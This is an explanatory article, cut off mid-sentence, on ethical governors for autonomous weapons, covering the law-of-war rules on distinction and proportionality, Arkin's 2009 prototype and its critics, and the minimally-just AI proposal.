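# Ethical governors and the claim of surgical precision in autonomous weapons

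## What the law of war requires, and what precision means

An ethical governor is software that sits between a weapon's targeting system and its trigger. It checks each proposed attack against coded rules and blocks any that would break them. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the idea in the late 2000s for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A related claim is that guided and automated weapons are precise enough to strike an enemy "surgically" and spare the civilians nearby. Some critics argue that nobody can write the relevant law as code. Others hold that the surgical language is a myth that makes killing easier to accept.

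The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight, whichever of them started the war. Its founding treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, but most of the rules on choosing targets come from Additional Protocol I, which states added in 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva, promotes these treaties and publishes influential interpretations of them.

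### Distinction

The basic rule, in Article 48 of the Protocol, is that the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few associated groups, such as militias that fight alongside them. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the person as a civilian, though the article gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. Under the same article, a civilian population keeps its civilian character even if some fighters are among them.

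Under Article 51, civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer is a lawful target while he is firing a mortar, but selling bread to the mortar crew does not make him one. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians, though Article 44 makes an exception for conflicts in which a fighter cannot do so. He must then carry his arms openly only during an engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack, so the lack of a uniform does not prove that someone is a civilian.

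Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law stresses that both parts must be met. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The presumption of civilian status is narrower for objects than for people, covering only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

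The words "at the time" are important for any machine that works from stored information. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature and stays one, but a bus can become one through its use and later stop being one. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. An attack on the bus at that point hits a civilian object, even if the target file was correct that morning.

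Combatants can also gain protection. Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), meaning someone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. The protection lasts only as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat, so a soldier who fails to notice that someone is surrendering may still violate the rule by shooting him.

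Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one. The same ban covers bombarding a town as if it were a single target when it contains several clearly separate military objectives.

### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful because of the harm it does to people nearby. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, such as a permitted number of civilian deaths for an attack on a general, a bridge or a rocket launcher. The wording covers only civilians and civilian objects, and lawyers have debated whether wounded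 or surrendered fighters near the target should count too.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what could be foreseen before it took place. Lawyers usually ask what military gain and civilian harm a reasonable commander would have expected, given the information available at the time. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave a well-known version of this test in its 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

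The outcome of an attack therefore does not decide whether it was lawful. Suppose a commander has an ammunition depot watched for two days, reasonably expects at most one civilian death, and destroys the depot. Nine people die because a family had hidden in the cellar. The attack may well have been proportionate. Suppose another commander fires a heavy shell at a lone sentry beside a full school, and the shell fails to explode. Nobody is hurt, but the attack was still unlawful. A death count is evidence about whether a force takes the proportionality rule seriously, particularly when unexpected deaths keep happening for the same reason, but it cannot by itself settle whether a single strike was lawful.

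Article 57 adds duties, called precautions, so a commander cannot escape the rule by staying ignorant. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics with the aim of avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Their duty to check continues after the order to attack, because they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm would be excessive.

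Many of these duties apply only as far as is "feasible", as Queguiner notes in a review of Article 57. A later treaty, the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Feasibility therefore depends partly on equipment. An army with a drone overhead can verify more than one with binoculars, and is legally required to do more.

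### Whom the rules bind

Additional Protocol I binds the states that have joined it, of which the ICRC (2024) counted 174 in June 2024. It applies to wars between states and to wars against colonial domination, alien occupation or racist regimes. Some of the heaviest users of drones and guided bombs have not joined. According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either.

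Those states are still bound by customary international law, which consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as legally binding. It applies whether or not a state has signed a treaty, and it also covers civil wars and wars against armed groups, to which the Protocol mostly does not extend. The ICRC therefore undertook a long study to establish which customary rules apply where no treaty does. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who edited the study, *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), concluded that the proportionality rule is custom in both international and non-international conflicts.

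Customary law is easier to dispute than a treaty, because a state can deny that a rule has become custom. Turkey kept that option open on 4 September 2026, when it said it was ready to join a consensus text on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, its delegate stated for the record that accepting the text did not mean acknowledging it as settled custom.

States that accept the rules also interpret them differently, so anyone who programs "the law" has to choose an interpretation. In its 2024 report on challenges to the law of war, the ICRC complained that some governments define "military advantage" more and more broadly while leaving long-term effects out of the civilian harm they weigh against it. It added that some treat precautions as policy rather than law.

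### Autonomous weapons, decision support and drones

In September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which Aurel Sari quotes and analyzes in the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The system is a combination of weapons and other technology capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" (engaging means attacking) with loss of life and without intervention by the human operating it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) gives a shorter description, in which the weapon selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input.

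The group's chair explained in the same United Nations transcript that "capable" refers to what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its engineers designed it for. Sari sees a difficulty in applying this to networked forces. If one sensor finds a target, another component confirms it and a third fires, the combination that counts as "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next, and equipment that is not itself a weapon may become part of one.

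A person still launches an autonomous weapon and tells it what to look for. An earlier draft of the experts' text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that a system can be autonomous even when a human has set the parameters of its targets. Under the chair's later explanation, people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves. If they have named only a class of object, such as armoured vehicles, and the system determines which ones to attack, the system is autonomous. Its operator may then not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to an Anews explainer on the November 2026 treaty conference. The conference ended with two more years of talks and no binding rules.

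A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who then decides whether to attack. The ICRC treats such systems as a separate problem from autonomous weapons. The legal difference is real, but a person who approves a long list of names at a few seconds each may add little judgement of his own. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, but when a crew on the ground chooses the target and fires, the drone is no more autonomous than a manned bomber. The same airframe could serve in all three arrangements, which differ in who, or what, makes the final selection.

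The machine does not carry the legal duty in any of the three. The 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS puts the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and Article 57 likewise addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack. An ethical governor can therefore at best help a commander comply with the law, not comply on the commander's behalf, and the commander needs good grounds for trusting it.

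### Three meanings of "precise"

In its simplest sense, precision means accuracy, or how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Engineers measure it by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point that contains half the shots. Suppose a test crew drops ten bombs at a stake and they land 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 16 and 30 metres away. A circle with a 6-metre radius contains five of them, so the CEP is about 6 metres. The CEP would be the same if the farthest bomb had landed 300 metres away instead of 30.

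Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University blog, makes much of the half that lands outside the circle, since every miss hits something else. The point is fair but needs a number beside it. If errors follow a bell curve, equally wide in every direction and centred on the aim point, the share of shots landing within a distance *r* is

1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²).

If a bomb has a circular error probable (CEP) of 6 metres, half of the bombs dropped should land within 6 metres of the aim point. If the misses follow a circular normal distribution, about 94 in 100 will land within 12 metres and all but one in 500 within 18, so most of those that land outside the 6-metre circle will be just beyond it. A miss of 30 metres should occur about once in 33 million drops. When such misses are more frequent, the usual reason is a fault such as a jammed signal or a broken fin, and the CEP is almost no help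 in estimating how often such faults occur.

A weapon's precision is separate from the size of its explosion. According to the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, quoted in Intimacies of Remote Warfare, the Hellfire missile, a common drone weapon, kills everyone within 15 metres and wounds everyone within 20 metres. On those figures, a bystander 12 metres from the aim point dies even if the missile lands exactly on target.

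"Precise" can also mean that the target is lawful. This depends on identification, the judgement that the person or object is what the attacker thinks it is, and guidance systems contribute nothing to that judgement. American doctrine has long used the word this broadly. A 2000 Joint Chiefs of Staff definition, reproduced on the same blog, includes the ability to locate, discern and track targets as well as to hit them. In a third sense, a strike is precise if the civilian harm is not excessive, which restates the proportionality rule.

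A hypothetical strike shows how a precise attack can still fall far short of what the law requires. A drone crew is following a white pickup truck because a phone inside it once belonged to a man who carries shells for a mortar team. The phone has just come back on after a week of silence, which ought to raise doubt about who is holding it. The crew could watch for another hour but does not. The truck stops outside a bakery where the video clearly shows eleven people queuing. The crew fires one missile, which lands a metre from the aim point.

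The strike was almost perfectly accurate, but the crew misidentified the driver, a plumber who had bought the phone second-hand. It had neither resolved its doubt nor done what it feasibly could to verify the target. The harm would have been excessive even if the crew had been right about him, because the crew expected to kill a queue of civilians in order to kill one man who carried shells. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, has argued that talk of accuracy leaves out how somebody came to be a target.

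The verdicts change separately as individual facts change. If the driver had been the real shell-carrier, the target would have been lawful, but the deaths in the queue would still have been excessive. If the strike had also come at three in the morning, with the street and the buildings around it empty, it would have been precise in every sense. If the missile had then gone 40 metres astray into a vacant lot, it would have been inaccurate but harmed no civilians.

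## The case for an ethical governor, and how Arkin's prototype works

The crew that fired on the white pickup truck had a clear view of the queue and time to keep watching. Arkin's case for ethical weapons software begins with human failures like this. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an essay from about 2010, he was convinced that a machine could behave better in battle than soldiers do, though he did not expect one ever to behave perfectly. He thought this worth pursuing even if the machine sometimes killed civilians by mistake.

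Arkin also assumed that armies would build autonomous weapons whatever roboticists thought of them. He wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that it seemed safe to assume people would go on fighting wars, and new technology has usually made killing more efficient. He therefore wanted engineers to build legal limits into the machines from the start.

Arkin's most persuasive reason is that a robot doesn't have to shoot to protect itself. When a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, the driver may be a bomber or a father who has missed the sign, and a soldier who waits to find out may die. A robot can wait, because if the driver is a bomber the army loses only a machine. In their 2009 report *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argued that such a robot should put civilian lives ahead of its own preservation,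 though they conceded that nobody could guarantee an army would build it that way. They also left room for the robot to defend human soldiers under attack, so the pressure to shoot early returns when there are soldiers at the same checkpoint.

Arkin also argues that fear, anger and the wish to avenge a dead friend push soldiers towards crimes, and that a robot need have none of these. People under stress also tend to fit new information into the story they already believe, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment. Arkin says this probably played a part when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. A robot working among soldiers could also report any crimes it recorded, and its presence alone might discourage some of them.

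Some of this is already true of machines, which don't seek revenge, and some of it is a forecast. Better sensors help only if software can interpret what they pick up, and Arkin himself lists reliable recognition of combatants and civilians among the "daunting problems remaining", along with translating treaties into a form that a machine can use.

The public may also want more from a robot than a slight improvement on soldiers. The project began with an online opinion poll, and *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) summarised the results for the US Army. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked technology, yet two-thirds of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life.

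### What soldiers reported about themselves

Arkin's main evidence about human conduct comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Over five weeks from late August 2006, a team in Iraq collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. Its main subject was mental health, but for the first time the annual survey included questions about battlefield ethics. These are some of the answers that Arkin quotes:

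| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

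About 10 per cent of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated non-combatants. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops who were angry, had seen heavy combat or had lost a team member reported more misconduct. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a non-combatant.

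Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, gave 44 per cent as the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Arkin's figure implies about 55 per cent, perhaps because the two counts treat blank answers differently. Either share is low enough to support Arkin's case for an ethical governor.

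The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, interpreted the results more favorably. According to Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, she said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and she credited their leaders and training. Her claim that they had not acted may be true of torture, but it cannot be true of the one in ten who admitted mistreating somebody.

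A more serious difficulty for Arkin is that the survey, according to Wood, defined "mistreating" as stealing from a non-combatant, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. An ethical governor blocks unlawful shots and would not prevent a kick. The survey is good evidence that anger and loss wear down restraint, which is part of Arkin's argument, but it does not measure how often soldiers fire at people they may not lawfully attack. For killings, Arkin turns to a study of Vietnam veterans, but the figure he cites counts witnesses together with participants. In the study, a third of the men who had been in moderate combat, and all of those who had been in heavy combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants.

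Soldiers can also improve. After a second survey showed no progress, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for all the troops under his command. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, officers showed their subordinates clips from war films such as *Platoon* and led a discussion. Warner and colleagues compared random samples from one brigade before and after the training. The share reporting needless damage to property fell from 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers to 5.0 per cent of 421, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

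The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, and fighting in Iraq was easing at the time, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. But if an afternoon of film clips produced even half of it, a robot has to behave more ethically than soldiers who have had such training, not just the soldiers of 2006.

### Rules stored as data

Arkin built the governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and they demonstrated it in 2009 on a simulated drone. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Their governor can permit a proposed attack, block it, or change it, for instance by choosing another weapon.

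Each rule is a record in a database. It includes a short description, a fuller text, the source of the rule and a logical condition that the computer can test. The rule protecting cultural sites has this condition:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means the system has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the attack breaks the rule and the governor blocks it.

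This rule is a prohibition, but the database also holds obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Prohibitions taken from the law of war go into what the designers call long-term memory and apply on every mission. Changing them requires "two-key" permission, so one person cannot do it alone. Short-term memory holds rules derived from the rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when its forces may fire. Operators load these rules afresh for each mission. Every record also has an "active" flag, which lets an operator switch a rule off without deleting it. The same flag records human overrides.

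A module called the evidence generator supplies the facts to which the rules are applied. It turns sensor data, the proposed attack, mission boundaries and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "target is within kill zone" (an area where the mission orders allow attacks) or "target is near a medical facility". It posts these on a shared list called the "blackboard". The software rebuilds the list each time it receives a proposed action, so a change in the sensor data can change the result. That would help with the ICRC's example of the bus that returns to civilian use, provided that something detects the soldiers getting off.

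For each object, the perception software supplies a class *p*, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. Before the mission, people set a certainty threshold τ for each class, and the robot may attack only if λ reaches τ. If the threshold for a combatant is 0.95 and the system is 0.90 certain that a man with a long object on his shoulder is a combatant, the robot may not fire, but it can fly around for a better view. Arkin's team left open how the system should combine evidence from several sources into λ.

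### The order of the tests

The governor starts work only if commanders have authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It then applies its tests in a fixed order, which amounts to this condition:

Fire only if D AND NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR …) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR …) AND P

Here D means the system has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is a prohibition that the attack would break, each O is an obligation to attack, and P means the expected collateral damage is acceptable. The system does not attack if doing so would break even one prohibition, however many obligations to attack apply. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the algorithm reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.

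The governor is stricter than the law because it allows an attack only when there is an obligation to carry it out, while the law permits attacks on combatants without requiring them. A drone that came across a lone enemy soldier would not attack him unless its orders specifically covered him.

A missing obligation prevents an attack, but the prohibitions are a weaker safeguard because a missing fact about civilians can allow one. If nobody has put a small clinic on the map and the sensors do not recognise it, no statement about a medical facility reaches the blackboard, so the hospital rule does not block the attack.

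### Weighing the harm

If an attack passes the earlier tests, a component called the collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a release position. Its published algorithm works as follows:

1. Select the most effective weapon against the target.
2. Go through every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target, and discard any that would break a prohibition.
3. Estimate the "carnage" from each remaining position, counting structural damage and casualties, and keep the position with the least.
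4. Accept that position if the harm is tolerable for a target of this importance. If it is not, go back to the second step with a less effective weapon.
5. If no weapons are left, do not attack.

The estimator grades the expected damage as none, low, medium or high and looks up the tolerable limit in a table. Each row of the table is a level of military necessity, a priority from 1 (low) to 5 (high) that a human assigns to the target in advance.

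| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical, so they are not a proposal for how many civilians an army may kill. But a real governor of this type would need a similar table. The software estimates the damage, but people have already made the legal judgement by choosing the target's priority and filling in the cells. The bottom row has no upper limit. If "high" covers everything above "medium", no amount of civilian harm could be excessive for a level 5 target, which contradicts the proportionality rule. Militaries also use written procedures to estimate collateral damage, but they refer harder cases to a senior officer.

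The weapon data were hypothetical too. Against a small convoy, the prototype gave a chain gun a 2 per cent chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20 per cent and a 500-pound GBU-12 guided bomb 90 per cent. It set the radius within which each weapon might harm non-combatants at 1 foot, 20 feet and 2,000 feet respectively. These radii were twice those for combatants, a sensible margin, but the Hellfire's 20 feet (about 6 metres) is far less than the 15-metre lethal radius Chamayou gives for it. The estimator would therefore treat a bystander 10 metres from a Hellfire strike as safe.

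### The cemetery and the convoy

The team demonstrated the governor in two simulated situations. A drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs patrolled an area with two kill zones. For the demonstration, its underlying control software tried to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor restrained it. The military necessity was level 2, which allows low collateral damage at most.

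In one simulation, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The group is inside a kill zone, the system has identified it, and the control software orders an attack. The designers had classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks, so the evidence generator also records that the target is near one. This triggers the prohibition, and the governor suppresses the attack. It then reports which rule stopped the attack so that the drone or its commander can plan something else.

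The result is humane, but the governor blocked the attack because of where the soldiers were standing, not because of the mourners. If the soldiers had held the same funeral in an open field, with the same widows and children present, the attack would have passed this test, and the civilians would have counted only later, as collateral damage.

In the other simulation, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and the order to engage enemy convoys creates the obligation to attack. The estimator starts with the GBU-12. It rejects release positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, because the law-of-war rule forbids that. It also rejects positions from which the blast would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not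 important enough to justify so much harm. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the drone to release the bomb, although the people in the taxi may die.

A careful human commander might have made the same decision, and it might have been lawful. The demonstration shows the software choosing a less harmful attack over a more harmful one, but it exposes three weaknesses.

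The algorithm accepts the first weapon that gives a tolerable result. Once it finds an acceptable position for the bomb, it does not evaluate the Hellfire, even though the missile's much smaller radius might have spared the taxi. On the prototype's figures, four Hellfires would together have had a 59 per cent chance of success if each shot were independent (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 90 per cent for one bomb. A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb, but the duty to take precautions extends to the choice of weapon, and the algorithm does not compare the two.

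The search covers weapons and positions but not timing, so it also leaves out the option of waiting, which is often the easiest precaution. The taxi might drive off within five minutes, or the convoy might move on to an empty stretch of road.

The result also seems inconsistent with the bomb's radius, which was 500 feet for structural damage but 2,000 feet for harm to non-combatants. The hospital was close to the convoy, so patients and residents were probably in danger as well, unless the walls protected everyone indoors.

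The simulations showed that the governor's logic ran as Arkin's team had written it, but they could not show whether a governor would save civilians in a real war. The team called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research, and in both simulations the system had correctly identified the enemy before the governor began. The simulations therefore did not test whether a machine can do this in the real world.

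### The coded rules and the law

The prototype's hospital rule closely follows Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack. Article 19 makes an exception for hospitals used to commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian duties, though they generally lose protection only after the attacker has given a warning and a reasonable time to comply. The prototype's wording doesn't include this exception.

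The code is also stricter than the law about accidental damage. The Convention forbids targeting a hospital, but a lawful attack on something else that is likely to break the hospital's windows may still be legal under the rules on proportionality and precautions. The governor rejects any release position from which the blast would damage the hospital.

The cultural rule departs further from its source. Its description covers attacks on historic monuments and on buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, but its logical condition blocks attacks on any target *near* such a place. The law does not make a tank immune just because it is parked beside a church. Cultural sites can also lose their protection through military use, and many ordinary cemeteries would not qualify as cultural property. The designers therefore made a legal decision when they entered the cemetery in the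 list of landmarks.

There is a good argument for coding the rules more strictly than the law requires. A simple ban on attacking hospitals is easy to test and errs on the side of the patients, whereas lawyers can disagree about whether a particular hospital has lost its protection. But enemy fighters could learn to position themselves beside churches, and commanders would then want a way to override the governor, which Arkin's design provides.

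### Guilt, responsibility and overrides

The governor is one of four parts of a larger design. Another part builds ethical limits into each of the robot's behaviours, so that fewer unlawful proposals reach the governor.

A third, the ethical adaptor, responds to mistakes using a simple model of guilt, which Arkin explained in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017). After a strike, the robot compares the damage with what it had predicted. If the damage was worse, the adaptor makes the robot less likely to release that weapon again in similar circumstances, and after enough bad results the robot stops attacking altogether. The adaptor cannot help people the robot has already hit, but it could prevent further deaths from the same faulty estimate.

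Before a mission, the responsibility advisor requires the operator to read every obligation that authorises lethal force and accept each one by ticking a box. It can also show how ethicists judged similar past missions. Arkin and colleagues intended this to make the people responsible easy to trace if something went wrong. A tick is weak evidence that the operator understood an obligation, but it does establish who accepted it.

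The same component handles overrides. An operator can stop the robot from firing, or insist that it fire after the governor has blocked it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the second kind of override would require two people to sign off and would send a message to military lawyers for review. Arkin and colleagues wanted people to override the law of war only in an "imminent catastrophe", a phrase they took from the philosopher Michael Walzer. The software can't check whether there is one, so people could also overrule the governor for lesser reasons, though doing so would leave a record.

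### Matthias's objection

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher in Hong Kong who had worked as a software developer for more than ten years, thought the idea was unsound. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he began with the name. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a steady speed, so he has no reason to interfere with Watt's governor. An army wants to win, and an ethical governor will sometimes stop it from doing what would help. Matthias argued that this conflict of interests makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

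Matthias gave examples a year later in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"). He said that military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, for their own side's benefit, and that no elected body checks them. The program code would be secret too, so the enemy's civilians could not find out which rules protected them. The rules can also contradict each other, he said. In the rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin had quoted, one passage protected civilian objects, but Matthias read another as making any aircraft flying under enemy control in enemy airspace a legitimate target, including airliners.

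The governor's design addresses the airliner case. It tests prohibitions before obligations, so the rule protecting civilian objects would take precedence, provided the system identified the aircraft as civilian. The complaint about secrecy is much harder to answer.

Matthias also objected that a governor treats ethics as steering behaviour back towards a correct setting, as a steam engine's governor does with speed, which leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin's governor does not quite work this way, since it mostly checks a proposed attack and allows or blocks it, but the point about dissent does not depend on the comparison. In the interview, Matthias recalled Germans who had refused orders under the Nazis and soldiers who would not fire on their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. He said armed robots would have obeyed. The survey of soldiers does not show that only machines should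 fight, just as theft by some customers does not show that only machines should be allowed to shop.

Arkin and colleagues asked whether a robot should refuse an unethical order and answered with "an unequivocal yes". Arkin's side reasonably argues that people can inspect written rules in a way they can't inspect the mind of a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. Armies also have their own reasons to obey the law, because war crimes bring prosecutions, damage morale and turn local people against them. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues more broadly that readers should focus on whether a weapon can do better than the average soldier, rather than on Arkin's particular architecture, parts of which had already become dated.

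The reply answers the claim that a governor must be useless. An army that sincerely wants to obey the law, but whose soldiers panic or lash out, could benefit from one. The reply is weaker when the unlawful order comes from the top. A soldier's conscience is at least partly independent of his commanders, whereas a governor blocks only what someone in the same military has set it to block, and two people can override it. Arkin's essay also cites, awkwardly for his case, S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 per cent of the American infantrymen he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Historians have disputed the number, but if many soldiers really are reluctant to kill, their reluctance protects some people who should not die, and replacing those soldiers with robots would remove that protection.

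### After the prototype

Arkin saw no sign that the army took up the governor. His grant was for $300,000 over three years, less than any of his earlier grants from the Defense Department, and he suggested to Communications of the ACM that this might reflect the department's limited enthusiasm for the subject. He said that researchers in his position hand in the finished project and get "little or no feedback". The work ended around 2010. He later told Weng that he had meant the system as a proof of concept, not for use in the field.

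Arkin's laboratory also adapted the governor for a small robot that sits with a Parkinson's patient and their carer. People with Parkinson's disease can lose movement in their faces, and their carers may misread them as cold or uninterested. The robot steps in when, for example, the patient and carer start shouting at each other. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the Geneva Conventions.

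Arkin has kept to his main argument about weapons while becoming quite specific about its limits. In a 2015 debate in Communications of the ACM, he called the status quo unacceptable for non-combatants. He favoured a moratorium on autonomous weapons over a ban until people had settled whether the technology could do any humanitarian good, and he did not oppose a ban if it could not. He also suggested software that would advise human soldiers on ethical decisions, which would keep some of the benefits while leaving the decision to fire with humans.

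In a 2017 paper published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin repeated his reasons and reviewed newer ethical software for underwater vehicles, aircraft and care robots. He described the field as still in the early stages of basic research and thought use in battle was "likely a decade or two away", or between about 2027 and 2037.

Arkin told Weng in the same year that nobody could capture all the laws of war in code, and that engineers should try only for narrow tasks such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He would restrict the weapons to high-intensity combat or wars between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency, where fighters live among civilians. However, his best evidence that people behave badly in war is the 2006 survey of soldiers fighting a counter-insurgency in Iraq, the kind of war in which he would not use the robots.

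## The case for software that refuses only clear violations

Two Australian researchers, Galliott and Scholz (2018), proposed giving the software much less to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, they called this minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People choose the target and order the attack. Software inside the weapon aborts the attack if it detects a protected symbol such as the red cross, a protected site such as a hospital, or someone signalling surrender. People make every other judgement, including whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

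They call a full governor like Arkin's "maximally-just" AI. Such a system has to reason about proportionality and rules of engagement, and they argue that the more it has to interpret, the more chances it has to make fatal errors of its own. MinAI has only a short list of hard-coded prohibitions. They add that a cheap, expendable weapon may not be able to carry the computers a very capable system needs, and that commanders who leave hard decisions to a machine may get worse at making them.

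They also think MinAI is easier to defend morally. A full governor might do some good, but nobody is obliged to build one. Existing technology could recognise a red cross, so they see a duty to add this ability to weapons that already have advanced seekers (the sensors that guide a weapon to its target).

There is some tension in this argument, because Galliott and Scholz distrust neural networks in open environments such as war zones but would rely on them to spot the red cross. The rule is hard-coded, but the software learns from examples what a cross looks like. Their list also ranges from easy to hard cases. Looking up a hospital's coordinates is simple if somebody has recorded them, but telling a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush is difficult for anybody.

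They presented MinAI as a reason not to ban AI in weapons, which they took to be the aim of the campaign against "killer robots". Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, likewise argue that a ban would discourage ethical design, and they offer MinAI as a framework for autonomous weapons. But if a crew has aimed a missile and its software can only abort, the missile does not select its own target, so a ban limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it.

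### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A 1987 commentary extends this requirement to weapons that a state modifies, so adding MinAI to an old missile would require a new review. Reviewers have usually examined how a weapon performs and assumed that people decide when to use it. Galliott and Scholz say reviewers would also have to assess the decisions built into the weapon.

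They also hoped that Article 36 reviews would come to recommend the ability to recognise protected objects as standard, with states sharing code and data to keep the cost down. Article 36 is a weak basis for this because it requires states to determine whether a weapon is unlawful, and a missile that can't recognise a red cross is lawful if people aim it properly. The duty to take feasible precautions is a better basis, because an army will find it harder to justify leaving recognition out once it is cheap and reliable.

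Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* made this argument about targeting software in April 2026. It reported that the US Defense Department did not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers. It proposed pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present.

### What a veto costs

Scholz developed the idea further with other researchers. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe the device as a safety net, which can catch a human mistake but takes nothing away from what people would have done without it. There are four possible outcomes once people have ordered an attack:

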